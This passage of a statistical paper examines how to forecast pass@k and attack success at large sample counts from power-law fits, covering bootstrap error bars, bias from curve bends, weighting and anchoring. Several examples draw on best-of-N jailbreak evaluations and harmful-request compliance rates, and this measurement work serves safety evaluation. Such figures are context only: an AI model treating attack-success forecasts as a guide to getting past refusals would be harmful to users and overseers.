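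The noise is small compared with the error of the formula. Even with the line fitted to exact values, this forecast was 38 percentage points too low. Someone who repeated the evaluation with 100 new problems each time would get forecasts mostly between 0.49 and 0.56, while the true value is 0.91. The fitted exponent would also look precise, at 0.285 with a standard deviation of 0.011.

Noise does cause a small bias when the forecaster takes logarithms. If the true pass@1 is 0.01 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015, the estimate is right on average, but the average of ln(−ln pass@1) over the two estimates is 1.551, while the true value gives 1.527. For pass@k above about 0.37, the bias has the opposite sign. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the standard deviation, which shrinks as 1/√m. In the example with 100 problems, the bias lowers the forecast by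 less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Resampling problems instead of attempts

A forecaster doesn't know σ₁, σ₂ or ρ, and with many points the formula becomes unwieldy. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, avoids both difficulties:

1. Draw m problems at random, with replacement, from the m problems in the evaluation, and keep each one's success count.
2. Compute the curve from these counts, fit the line and record the forecast for K.
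3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the forecasts.

Every resampled curve has correlated points with unequal variances, as the original does, so the forecaster needs no formula for the correlations or the variances. This is a cluster bootstrap, in the terms of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), because it keeps all the data from each unit together. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within each unit, which here means resampling the attempts at each problem.

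The hierarchical version suits pass@k badly, although the paper describes it as more conservative. If a problem has one success in 100 attempts, its estimate at k = 100 is 1. Resampling those attempts with replacement misses the success 37% of the time, so the average estimate drops to 0.63. This extra resampling also counts the random variation in the attempts twice, since the observed counts already include it.

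Problems are the right unit because they differ, and another benchmark of the same kind would contain different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as random draws from a much larger population. The score's variance then comes partly from the choice of problems and partly from the answers to them, and extra attempts at the same problems reduce only the second part. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives a worked example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, in which the standard error of the average success rate is 0.073. The attempts alone account for only 0.020, and treating all 400 attempts as independent understates the standard error at 0.025.

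With the Beta(1, 99) distribution and 100 attempts per problem, the choice of problems and the randomness of the attempts happen to contribute about equally to the variance. The forecast's standard deviation of 3.5 points would be about 2.5 if every repeat used the same 100 problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the attempts would contribute only about 9% of the variance at k = 1 and k = 10, so error bars that reflect only the attempts would be less than a third of the proper width. Leaving out the variance from the choice of problems therefore matters most in evaluations that take the most attempts per problem.

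Hughes and colleagues resampled only attempts, within a fixed set of 159 harmful requests. This was reasonable for their test, because the forecast and the outcome concerned the same requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likewise holds that only the noise from repeated answers matters to someone who cares only about the specific questions asked. A safety team, however, usually cares about the requests that users will send. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 78% of the 159 requests within 10,000 text attempts. If those requests were a random sample from a larger population, that figure would have a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/159), or 3.3 percentage points. The error bars from resampled attempts include none of this error. Hughes and colleagues also drew the attempts without replacement, so every reordering gives the same result by the end of the record, and the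 spread between trajectories there is zero.

Even when whole problems are resampled, a request with no recorded success has none in any resample, although its true success rate may well be above zero. Hughes and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each such request a small success rate, drawn at random from a range reaching 1.5 orders of magnitude below the lowest rate they had estimated for a successful request. For text inputs, this reduced the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For image inputs, it made the forecasts 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The success rates assumed for requests with no recorded success can evidently matter far more than the noise that error bars measure.

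Some benchmarks consist of groups of related problems. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in many languages, and 3 times as large on DROP, a reading test which asks several questions about each passage. On these benchmarks, the forecaster should resample whole groups.

A few very hard problems can also make the result difficult to summarise. In the data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one of 127 GSM8K problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. That one problem accounts for practically all of the failure rate at k = 1,000. A resample of 127 problems leaves it out 37% of the time and includes it at least twice 26% of the time. The resampled failure rates therefore form separate clumps, so plotting them is better than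 reporting only their standard deviation.

For any benchmark, every resample uses the same formula and fitting range. If the true curve bends away from the fitted line beyond that range, all the resampled forecasts will miss in the same direction, and their spread will not reflect this shared error.

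## How the early bend biases the exponent

A line fitted on logarithmic axes keeps the same slope from the fitting range to K. The slope of a real curve changes, so the forecast is wrong even without evaluation noise, as in the Beta(1, 99) forecasts that were 38 percentage points too low. The size and direction of this bias depend on how the slope changes.

### The local exponent

The local exponent λ(k) is the slope of the true curve at one value of k, without its sign. For the failure rate it is

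λ(k) = −d ln R(k) / d ln k.

If λ = 0.5 at some k, 10% more attempts lowers the failure rate by about 5%. For an exact power law, λ is the same at every k.

Differentiating R(k), the average of (1 − p_i)^k, shows what λ depends on. When the problems that remain have low success rates,

λ(k) ≈ k × (average success rate of the problems still unsolved after k attempts).

As k grows, the easier problems drop out and this average falls. If it halves whenever k doubles, λ stays constant and the curve is a power law. If it falls more slowly, λ rises and the curve steepens, and if it falls faster, λ falls and the curve flattens.

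### A line fit averages the local exponent

For a line through two points, the fitted exponent γ is the plain average of λ between them, taken along the ln k axis. With more points it is a weighted average. Ordinary regression on points x_j = ln k_j, with mean x̄, gives

γ = ∫ w(x)·λ(x) dx, with w(x) = Σ (x_j − x̄) / Σ (x_j − x̄)²,

where the sum in the numerator includes only the points to the right of x. This follows from writing the height of each point as the height of the first point minus the integral of λ up to x_j. The weights w(x) are never negative, add up to 1, and are zero outside the fitting range.

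The weight is largest at x̄, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the k values. With many points spaced evenly in ln k between k = 1 and k = 100, the peak is at k = 10, and 69% of the weight lies between about k = 3 and k = 32. If the fit uses every integer k from 1 to 100, the peak is at k = 38. Either way, γ describes the slope in the interior of the fitting range, but the forecast starts from the right-hand end of that range.

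Fits that measure errors on another scale, such as pass@k itself, have different weights. But a best-fitting two-parameter power law still crosses the curve at least twice, and its slope equals the curve's average local exponent between two crossings. So γ must lie within the range of values that λ takes over the fitting range. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines an effective exponent in the same way for the effort needed to keep models safe as they grow. For sums of power laws, Canale proves that the fitted exponent lies between the local exponents at the two ends of the fitting range.

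### The bend in the failure rate

A Beta(α, β) distribution of success rates has an exact failure rate, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*:

R(k) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)).

At large k this approaches a constant times k^(−α). For smaller k, Feng and colleagues replace k by k + β + (α − 1)/2, which removes the leading error. They put the remaining error below about 0.1% for k ≥ 5 when α < 1 and β < 4. The failure rate is then proportional to (k + β + (α − 1)/2)^(−α), and differentiating its logarithm gives

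λ(k) ≈ α·k / (k + β + (α − 1)/2).

The local exponent starts near zero and rises towards α. It reaches half of α when k is about β, and 90% of α when k is about nine times β. For Beta(1, 99) it is 0.09 at k = 10, 0.50 at k = 100 and 0.91 at k = 1,000. (These values equal pass@k at the same k, which happens only when α = 1.)

The average success rate is α/(α + β), so β is roughly α divided by pass@1 when pass@1 is low. With α = 1, the local exponent of the failure rate comes within 10% of its tail value after about 900 attempts if pass@1 is 1%, and after about 9,000 if pass@1 is 0.1%. The bend is therefore longest on benchmarks that a model rarely solves at the first try, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

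The bend can also be short. Feng and colleagues report that common jailbreaking setups often have α below 1 and β below 2, and λ then gets within 10% of α in fewer than 20 attempts. On such data, the bend adds little bias to the failure-rate form.

### The bend in −ln pass@k

Most line fits use −ln pass@k, which has a bend of its own. Write P for pass@k. The local exponent of −ln P is

λ(k) = (d ln P / d ln k) / ln(1/P).

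While nearly every problem that can contribute a success still has a small chance of having done so, P is proportional to k. The numerator is then 1, so

λ(k) = 1 / ln(1/P).

The slope does not depend on α, only on the value of pass@k. It is 0.14 when pass@k is 0.1%, 0.22 at 1%, and 0.43 at 10% (if P is still proportional to k there).

The same expression is an upper limit for every benchmark. Doubling the number of attempts can at most double pass@k, so the numerator never exceeds 1. The slope therefore can't reach a tail exponent of 0.35, the typical value in Levi's fits, until pass@k exceeds 5.7%, or a tail exponent of 1 until pass@k exceeds 37%.

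The next table compares two Beta distributions that both have a pass@1 of 1% but very different tails.

| | Beta(1, 99): pass@k | λ of R(k) | λ of −ln pass@k | Beta(0.35, 34.65): pass@k | λ of R(k) | λ of −ln pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| k = 10 | 0.092 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.086 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| k = 100 | 0.503 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.380 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
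| k = 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.696 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| k = 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.863 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Tail | | 1 | 1 | | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A power law through the negative log of pass@k at k = 1 and k = 10 has an exponent of 0.285 on the first benchmark and 0.273 on the second, even though one tail exponent is almost three times the other. The fitted exponents are close because they mostly reflect the level of success, which is nearly the same on both benchmarks.

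The local exponent in the last column rises above the tail exponent and then comes back down, as it does for every Beta distribution with α < 1. The local exponent of the failure rate R(k) never rises above the tail exponent for a Beta distribution. The local exponent of −ln pass@k is always larger than that of R(k), by a factor of about 1 + R/2 once R is small. When α < 1, this excess shrinks more slowly than the amount by which the exponent of R(k) falls short of the tail exponent.

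The bias can therefore change sign on a single curve, depending on the fitting range. For Beta(0.35, 34.65) the true failure rate at k = 100,000 is 6.1%. Negative-log lines through exact pairs of points give these forecasts:

| Points used | Fitted exponent | Forecast failure rate at k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and 10 | 0.273 | 18.1% |
| k = 10 and 100 | 0.405 | 5.7% |
| k = 100 and 1,000 | 0.428 | 4.9% |

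The middle forecast is good because the effects of two bends nearly cancel. From a pass@k of 10% upwards, the local exponent on this curve stays between 0.35 and 0.44, so the curve looks almost straight. This may partly explain why the negative-log form described so many of the measured curves well. A straight-looking curve therefore isn't evidence that the slope has reached the tail exponent. The failure-rate form of the same curve is still far from straight at k = 100.

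### The exponents fitted to the Pythia models

If fitted exponents partly measure the level of success, models that succeed more often should have larger exponents. The values Schaeffer and colleagues published for the seven Pythia models follow this pattern. The table adds the pass@1 each fit implies, e^(−a), and 1/a, the largest local exponent any benchmark can have at that pass rate.

| Model | Implied pass@1 | Largest possible λ at k = 1 | Fitted exponent γ |
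|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.03% | 0.12 | 0.194 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.14% | 0.15 | 0.280 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.40% | 0.18 | 0.286 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.43% | 0.18 | 0.315 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.65% | 0.24 | 0.336 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.42% | 0.24 | 0.348 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.64% | 0.24 | 0.370 |

Except for the 2.8B model, the models rank in the same order by implied pass@1 as by γ. The regression itself doesn't explain this, because errors in a slope and an intercept estimated from the same points would tend to pair a steeper line with a *lower* implied pass@1, the opposite of what the table shows.

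Differences in pass@1 alone could account for about 0.10 of the 0.18 difference in γ in the table. Suppose every model had a Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and only β varied, to match each model's implied pass@1. A line through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10,000 would then have an exponent of 0.28 for the smallest model and 0.38 for the largest, even though their tails are identical. The remainder suggests that the larger models also have fewer nearly impossible problems, but its size depends on the assumed distribution.

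All seven fitted exponents also exceed the largest possible slope at the start of the curve. The fitted formulas imply that a second attempt multiplies pass@k by between 2.3 and 3.2, which can't happen with independent attempts. The true curves must start flatter than the fitted lines and steepen later.

This would have misled a forecaster who had seen only the start of the curve. Pythia-160M, for example, had a measured pass@1 of 0.27%, so its pass@10 can't have been above 2.7%. Even if it was 2.7%, a negative-log line through k = 1 and k = 10 forecasts only 44% at 10,000 attempts, compared with the measured 57%. Any lower pass@10 would lower the forecast further.

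### When forecasts of success are too low

Beyond the fitting range, the line keeps its exponent γ while the true curve follows its local exponent λ(k). If λ exceeds γ by 0.5 on average, the ratio of the forecast failure rate to the true one grows by a factor of about 3 with every tenfold increase in k. Forecasts of pass@K are therefore too low when the local exponent rises. A Beta distribution with a large β is one of at least three causes of such a rise.

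Success rates may follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer problems near p = 0 than any power law. The local exponent then grows without limit, roughly in proportion to ln k at large k. For a median success rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 in ln p, λ of the failure rate is about 0.41 at k = 100, 0.77 at 1,000, 1.2 at 10,000 and 1.7 at 100,000. Because the slope keeps increasing, a line fitted anywhere on this part of the curve underpredicts success at larger k. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured attack success rates whose local exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 as k grew, with no sign of a plateau.

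The second cause is that every benchmark is finite. Once only the hardest problem still contributes to the failure rate, R(k) is (1 − p_min)^k / m, where p_min is that problem's success rate and m is the number of problems. The local exponent is then about k·p_min, so it grows in proportion to k. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the failure rate is near 1/m, because about one problem is then left. A benchmark of 100 problems therefore can't show a power law much below a failure rate of 1%, even if the wider population of problems follows one.

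The GSM8K data that Singh and Singh analysed are an extreme case because they include one very hard problem, with a success rate of 0.13%. From about k = 50, that problem accounts for almost all of the failure rate. Its local exponent is 0.13 at k = 100, 1.3 at k = 1,000 and 13 at k = 10,000. A power law through the failure rates at k = 100 and k = 1,000 has an exponent of 0.51 and forecasts a failure rate of 0.07% at k = 10,000. The value computed from the observed success rate is about 0.000002%, about 38,000 times smaller. Both correspond to a pass@k of almost 100%, so the error matters only to someone who needs the failure rate itself.

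The effect reverses if the forecast is for a larger population of problems. Fitting the part of the curve where the last problem dominates gives a steeper slope than the population's, so the forecast is too optimistic.

### When forecasts of success are too high

Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which the local exponent falls. Let the failure rate be a sum of two power laws,

R(k) = A·k^(−u) + B·k^(−v),

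where A is much larger than B but u is also larger than v. At small k the first term dominates, and a line fit finds an exponent near u. The first term then dies away faster, so the second one determines the tail, with exponent v.

Such a curve can arise from a benchmark with two kinds of problem. Suppose 90% of problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% have success rates drawn from Beta(0.2, 1), which makes many of them nearly impossible. For large k, R(k) is about 0.9·k^(−1) + 0.092·k^(−0.2).

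| | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 13.9% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Local exponent of R(k) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Failure-rate line through k = 1 and 10 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.25% |

At 10,000 attempts, the line forecasts about a sixth of the true failure rate. The negative-log form does worse, forecasting 0.11%. If these were harmful requests, the forecast would greatly understate how many the model still refuses.

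The local exponent of a sum of power laws is the average of their exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. Canale shows that the slope of such a sum changes, per unit of ln k, at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. Canale's quantity grows, so its slope rises, whereas a failure rate has negative exponents, so its decay exponent λ falls at that rate. A sum of decaying power laws with different exponents can therefore only flatten, and a line fitted to its early part always overpredicts success.

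The change can come very late. The two terms are equal at k = (A/B)^(1/(u − v)), which is about 17 in the example, where u − v = 0.8. If u − v were 0.2 with the same A and B, they would be equal only at about k = 90,000. The large-k theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues allows for this because the relative error may shrink only as k^(−θ). When θ is below 1, it describes how quickly the density of success rates settles into its power-law shape near zero. With two terms, θ is u − v. At θ = 0.1, reducing the relative error tenfold takes ten billion times as many attempts.

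Problems that the model can never solve have a similar effect. They add a constant to R(k), so λ is the local exponent of the solvable problems multiplied by their share of the remaining failures. Both that share and λ go to zero as k grows. Suppose 5% of problems are impossible and the rest have evenly spread success rates. A power law fitted to the failure rate at k = 1 and k = 10 forecasts a pass rate of 99.1% at k = 1,000, but the true value is 94.9% and can never exceed 95%. *Don't Let Gains FADE* likewise warns that treating never-solved problems as solvable makes forecasts optimistic.

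| Cause | Local exponent as k grows | Forecast of pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution with large β, fitted before k is well above β | Failure-rate form: rises to α | Too low |
| Negative-log form while pass@k is still low | Rises with the level of success | Usually too low |
| Negative-log form at higher pass@k, Beta distribution with α < 1 | Falls to α from above | Somewhat too high |
| Log-normal spread of success rates | Keeps rising, roughly as ln k | Too low |
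| Finite benchmark, hardest problem dominates | Rises in proportion to k | Too low for that benchmark |
| Two power laws, the smaller term decaying more slowly | Falls to the smaller exponent | Too high |
| Problems that can never be solved | Falls to zero | Too high |

Several of these causes usually act on the same curve. On a hard benchmark with some impossible problems, the curve first steepens as the solvable problems start to get solved, then flattens as the impossible ones make up most of what remains. A forecaster who knows only that a line fit is biased therefore can't tell which way to correct it. For low pass rates and the negative-log form, the fit is more likely to underpredict, because the slope starts so far below most plausible tail exponents.

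### Why more data at the same k does not help

The weights w(x) are zero outside the fitting range, so values of λ at larger k cannot affect γ, however precisely the evaluator measures the points. Measuring more problems brings the fitted exponent closer to the weighted average of λ over the fitting range, which is the wrong exponent for extrapolating to larger k.

In the Beta(1, 99) example with 100 problems, the bias of 38.4 percentage points and the standard deviation of 3.5 points combine to a typical error of 38.6 points. With 10,000 problems, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 points, but the typical error falls only to 38.4 points because the bias is unchanged. The narrower error bars also make the wrong forecast look more certain.

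Singh and Singh prove a more general limit. With n attempts per problem, the success counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, which carry the same information as pass@1 through pass@n. Even with unlimited problems, a range of values for pass@K remains possible when K > n. The line fit arrives at one of these values by assuming that the curve follows a power law.

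Sampling more attempts per problem reduces the bias only if the forecaster also fits the curve at the larger values of k that those attempts make available. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a fit at k = 1 and k = 10 gives the same 38-point error. With 1,000 attempts per problem, a negative-log line through the exact values at k = 100 and k = 1,000 forecasts 98.7% for k = 10,000, where the true value is 99.0%.

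## Choosing the fitting range, weights and corrections

An evaluator with 100 attempts at each problem must choose which values of k to fit, how to weight them, and whether to correct the line for the bend. Each choice trades bias against variance. The Beta(1, 99) benchmark is useful for comparing the options because its true pass@1000 is known to be 0.910.

### Where the range should start

Starting the fitting range at a larger k usually reduces the bias, because the local exponent there is closer to its values beyond the data. The table shows this for negative-log lines through two points. The forecasts and biases are calculated from exact values, and the standard deviations are approximations for evaluations of 100 new problems with 100 attempts each.

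| Points used | w | Forecast of pass@1000 | Bias (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and 10 | 2 | 0.53 | −38.4 | 3.5 | 38.6 |
| k = 10 and 100 | 1 | 0.82 | −9.0 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| k = 50 and 100 | 3.3 | 0.86 | −4.8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| k = 90 and 100 | 21.9 | 0.88 | −3.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes most of the bias and raises the standard deviation only slightly. In the rows below, the range narrows and the multiplier w, which magnifies the difference between the two points' errors, rises steeply. The standard deviation rises much less because neighbouring points share most of their errors. The correlation is 0.93 between k = 50 and 100 and 0.997 between k = 90 and 100, so the difference that w multiplies shrinks as the range narrows.

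Standard deviations in percentage points also understate the noise, because pass@k has little room to vary near 1. As a share of −ln pass@1000, the standard deviation rises from 10% in the first row to 25%, 34% and 43% in the others. A small benchmark needs a wider fitting range than a large one. With 20 problems instead of 100, all the standard deviations would be about 2.2 times as large, and the range from 90 to 100 would do slightly worse than the range from 50 to 100.

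### The same problem in extreme-value statistics

Statisticians who study floods and financial losses have faced this choice for decades. They fit a formula to the observations above some threshold and extend it to events larger than any on record. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) explains that too high a threshold leaves few observations and an uncertain estimate, while too low a threshold includes ordinary data that can make the extrapolation inaccurate.

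Tail estimation is closely linked to pass@k. For each problem, 1/p is the average number of attempts per success. If the density of success rates near zero is c·p^(α−1), the share of problems with 1/p above a large y is (c/α)·y^(−α). The hardest problems are therefore the extreme values of 1/p, and α describes their tail. The usual tool for such a tail is the Hill estimator, which takes the observations above a threshold and estimates 1/α as the average logarithm of their ratios to that threshold. Its relative standard error is about 1/√u, where u is the number of observations above the threshold.

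Suppose someone knew the exact success rates of 100 problems drawn from Beta(1, 99), where the true α is 1. About 63 of the problems would have success rates below 0.01, and applying the Hill estimator to them gives an α of about 0.80, with a random error of about 13%. Only about 9 would have success rates below 0.001, and the estimate from those is about 0.98, with a random error of 33%. The lower threshold has almost no bias, but its larger random error makes it the worse choice for a benchmark of this size. An evaluator who has only success counts can't do better than this by starting the line fit at a larger k.

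In theory, the best threshold minimises the sum of the variance and the squared bias. Finding it requires knowing how quickly the tail settles into its final shape, and Belzile and Davison report that estimates of this rate are usually far too noisy to be useful. They reviewed more than 40 selection procedures and found none entirely satisfactory. They also doubt that a correct threshold exists, because most distributions change gradually.

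Estimates can depend heavily on how the fitting range is chosen. One study used summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016 to estimate the daily total exceeded about once in a century. Twenty-one rules for selecting the fitting range, nearly all paired with the Hill estimator, produced estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. A pass@K forecast based on a single fitting range may leave out a similar spread.

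### Spacing and weights

The spacing of the points affects the fit much as the range does. With equal weights, a negative-log fit to every integer k from 1 to 100 gives a forecast of 0.78 for the Beta(1, 99) curve at k = 1,000. A fit to k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, gives 0.72. Logarithmic spacing, which Hughes and colleagues used, gives less weight to the points at large k, which matter most for the forecast when the curve is still steepening. It is still a sensible default because it lets the evaluator choose the range explicitly instead of leaving it to the density of the integers.

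Since the points have unequal variances, another adjustment is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance. If the formula is right, this generally makes the forecast less noisy. In the example, the standard deviation on the fitting scale is 0.030 at k = 1 and 0.145 at k = 100, so the point at k = 1 gets about 23 times the weight. However, the most precise points are the furthest from K, so the weighting increases the bias.

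Generalized least squares goes further and also uses the correlations. If r is the list of gaps between the points and the line, and C is the covariance matrix of the points' errors, it minimises

rᵀ·C⁻¹·r.

When the formula is correct and C is known, no other unbiased linear method has a smaller variance. The next table shows the weighting schemes applied to the exact values at k = 1, 10 and 100.

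| Weighting | Line's value at k = 100 (true: 0.50) | Forecast at k = 1,000 (true: 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to k | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Equal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Inverse variance | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Generalized least squares | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The method that would be best for a straight curve is the worst here, and its line lies below all three points. Under this covariance matrix, errors that raise all the points together, and the last one most, are fairly likely. A line well below the data therefore has a smaller penalty than a line with points on both sides.

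Physicists know this failure from lattice QCD, a method for computing the behaviour of quarks numerically. In *Covariance fitting of highly correlated data in lattice QCD*, Jang, Jung and colleagues (2011) fitted a theoretical curve to four highly correlated points. They split the errors into four independent combinations, whose variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the largest eigenvalue was more than 10,000 times the smallest. The combination with the smallest variance made up only 0.015% of the data, but the fit matched it very precisely and the others poorly, so the curve missed the points. This happened because dividing by the tiny eigenvalue magnified a tiny error in the formula. For the three pass@k points above, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is already about 5,000.

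More points make this worse. An evaluation of 100 problems from Beta(1, 99) produces only about seven different success counts, so all bootstrap curves are mixtures of the same seven or so shapes. The estimated covariance matrix of 100 points therefore has at most about six nonzero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. *Neutral B-meson mixing from full lattice QCD at the physical point* (2019) adds that the small eigenvalues of an estimated matrix tend to be too small, which exaggerates their influence on the fit.

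One remedy is to discard the smallest eigenvalues, and another is to ignore the correlations and use inverse-variance weights. Both stabilise the fit, but Jang and colleagues object that the minimised sum can then no longer be used in the usual way to test the formula. Bruno and Sommer (2022), in *On fits to correlated and auto-correlated data*, show how to recover a valid test for such fits. They also point out that weights unrelated to the noise may suit an extrapolation, such as those that favour the points nearest the target. Weighting by k favours these points and gives the best forecast in the table.

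Generalized least squares is still useful for testing the formula. In the three-point example, its minimised sum is about 38, whereas a correct formula would give about 1 on average. Using the covariance matrix therefore reveals that the curve is bent, which the small gaps around an ordinary fitted line would not.

### Adding a shift

Instead of avoiding the bend, a forecaster can fit it with a shifted power law,

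R(k) = A·(k + δ)^(−α).

The Beta(1, 99) curve has exactly this form, with a shift δ of 99 and α = 1. Fitting the formula to exact values at k = 1, 10 and 100 therefore gives the true value, 0.91, at k = 1,000.

The extra parameter makes the estimates much noisier. With 100 problems and 100 attempts at each, the fitted exponent has a standard deviation of about 0.38 around the true value of 1. A plain negative-log line through k = 10 and 100 gives an exponent of 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about eight times as precise but well below the true value. α and δ are hard to separate because a larger shift with a steeper tail fits the measured range almost equally well. Their errors partly cancel in the forecast, but the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 still has an uncertainty of about 58%. A plain line fitted to the failure rate at k = 10 and 100 has an uncertainty of only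 19%, but it forecasts 0.27 when the true rate is 0.09. The shift is worth including on this curve because it removes a large bias, but on a curve with little bend it would add the same noise and remove hardly any bias.

Extreme-value statistics offers some support for fitting a shifted power law. Its standard formula, the generalized Pareto distribution, is a shifted power law when the tail is heavy. In the Padova data, 14 threshold-selection rules paired with this distribution or a close relative gave once-in-a-century totals between 108 and 125 millimetres, a much narrower spread than with the Hill estimator. These forecasts depend less on the threshold, but they could all be wrong, since the true value is unknown. Belzile and Davison doubt that the gain from adding still more parameters to capture the approach to the tail justifies the added uncertainty.

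*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) studies training-loss curves, which show how a model's prediction error falls as the model or its training data grows. It contains no repeated-sampling data, so it bears on pass@k only by analogy. The paper argues that training-loss curves bend away from a single power law at realistic sizes, but it warns against fitting a sum of several power laws to a narrow range of small runs. Over a short range the terms look nearly alike, so small amounts of noise can cause large errors in the extrapolation.

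Their remedy for one common complication, a floor below which the loss cannot fall, is to fit differences between points instead of the points themselves. The same idea applies to a benchmark with impossible problems. If R(k) = A·k^(−α) + c, the constant c cancels from the differences, and

[R(10) − R(100)] / [R(1) − R(10)] = 10^(−α).

In the earlier benchmark, where 5% of problems are impossible and the rest have evenly spread success rates, the true pass@1000 is 94.9%. Extrapolating the failure-rate line through k = 10 and 100 gives 97.4%, while extrapolating the differences gives 95.6%. But on the Beta(1, 99) curve, the second difference is five times the first, which would imply a negative exponent. Differencing therefore helps when the failure rate has a floor, but only after the curve's early bend.

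### Anchoring and the small-k correction

Feng and colleagues take the exponent from a beta-binomial fit, which estimates α and β from the success counts, instead of from the slope of the curve. Their preferred forecast then starts at the last measured point:

R̂(K) = R(n)·(n/K)^α̂.

This is called anchoring. It keeps the measured level of the curve, which removes some of the error if the true distribution isn't a Beta, and it needs no estimate of β. It also assumes that the failure rate already falls at the tail exponent from n onwards.

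For Beta(1, 99), that assumption is badly wrong at small n. Even with the true exponent of 1, anchoring at n = 10 forecasts a pass@1000 of 0.99, and anchoring at n = 100 forecasts 0.95. These forecasts understate the failure rate by factors of 9.9 and 1.8. A line fit errs in the opposite direction because it extends a slope that is too shallow, while anchoring applies the final slope too early. For any Beta distribution, the true value lies between the forecast from a failure-rate line and the anchored forecast with the true α. With data up to k = 100, these two forecasts are 0.73 and 0.95 for Beta(1, 99).

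The small-k correction is the earlier replacement of k by k + s, with s = β + (α − 1)/2. Applied to the anchored forecast, it gives

R̂(K) = R(n)·[(n + s)/(K + s)]^α̂.

With the true parameters, s is 99 and the forecast from either anchor is 0.91, which is exactly right. The corrected forecast is again a shifted power law, but its shift comes from the fitted distribution instead of the bend in the curve. Regressions of log rank on log size use a simpler shift. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) recounts that Gabaix and Ibragimov showed that subtracting 1/2 from each rank removes the leading bias. Their shift adds no noise because it is a known constant. But s depends on an estimate of β, so the corrected forecast loses one advantage of anchoring.

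Feng and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for very small k or for parameters outside their typical range, which has β below 2. For an anchored forecast, the size of n relative to β matters more than the size of K, because the error arises at the anchor. Their other version puts α̂ and β̂ into the large-k formula, so it uses the approximation only at K. With the true parameters and no correction, it gives 0.901 here, which is closer to the true value than anchoring at n = 100. They also found that this version did better in some cases with small n and K and uneven numbers of attempts per problem.

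Anchoring does less harm when β is smaller. For Beta(0.35, 34.65), anchoring at n = 100 with the true exponent forecasts a failure rate of 5.5% at k = 100,000, and the corrected version gives the true 6.1%. There is little reason to use either approximation, because the exact failure rate of a Beta distribution takes one line of code with a log-gamma function. Multiplying the measured R(n) by the exact rate at K divided by the exact rate at n gives an anchored forecast without the large-k error.

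The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose for the anchored forecast is too narrow if the forecast is meant to apply to a wider population of problems. The interval accounts for uncertainty in α̂ but treats the measured R(n) as exact. With 100 problems drawn from Beta(1, 99), R(100) has a standard error of about 10% of its value, and the forecast failure rate inherits all of that relative error. Resampling whole problems and repeating both the beta-binomial fit and the anchoring would account for this error.

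### Checks to run before trusting a forecast

These checks need no further attempts. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers are for negative-log lines fitted to the Beta(1, 99) curve with data up to k = 100.

1. **Plot the local exponents.** Compute the slope between successive points spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis, with error bars from resampled problems. Here it is 0.29 from k = 1 to 10 and 0.54 from k = 10 to 100, and the increase has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A slope that is still rising at the top of the range means that the forecast is probably too low, and a falling slope means that it is probably too high. A flat stretch supports the line near the data, but neighbouring slopes share errors, so a short plateau can be an accident.

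2. **Move the start of the range.** Keep the top at k = 100 and start at 1, 10, 50 and 90. The forecasts of pass@1000 are 0.77, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.88. A steady drift like this reveals the direction of the remaining bias and suggests that the last value is still too low. If the forecasts scatter without a trend, noise is the larger problem, and a wider range is better.

3. **Compare functional forms.** Through k = 10 and 100, the negative-log form forecasts 0.82 and the failure-rate form 0.73. A gap this large means that pass@k is still too low for the choice of formula not to matter, and the gap is a rough minimum for the uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both forms miss a floor from impossible problems.

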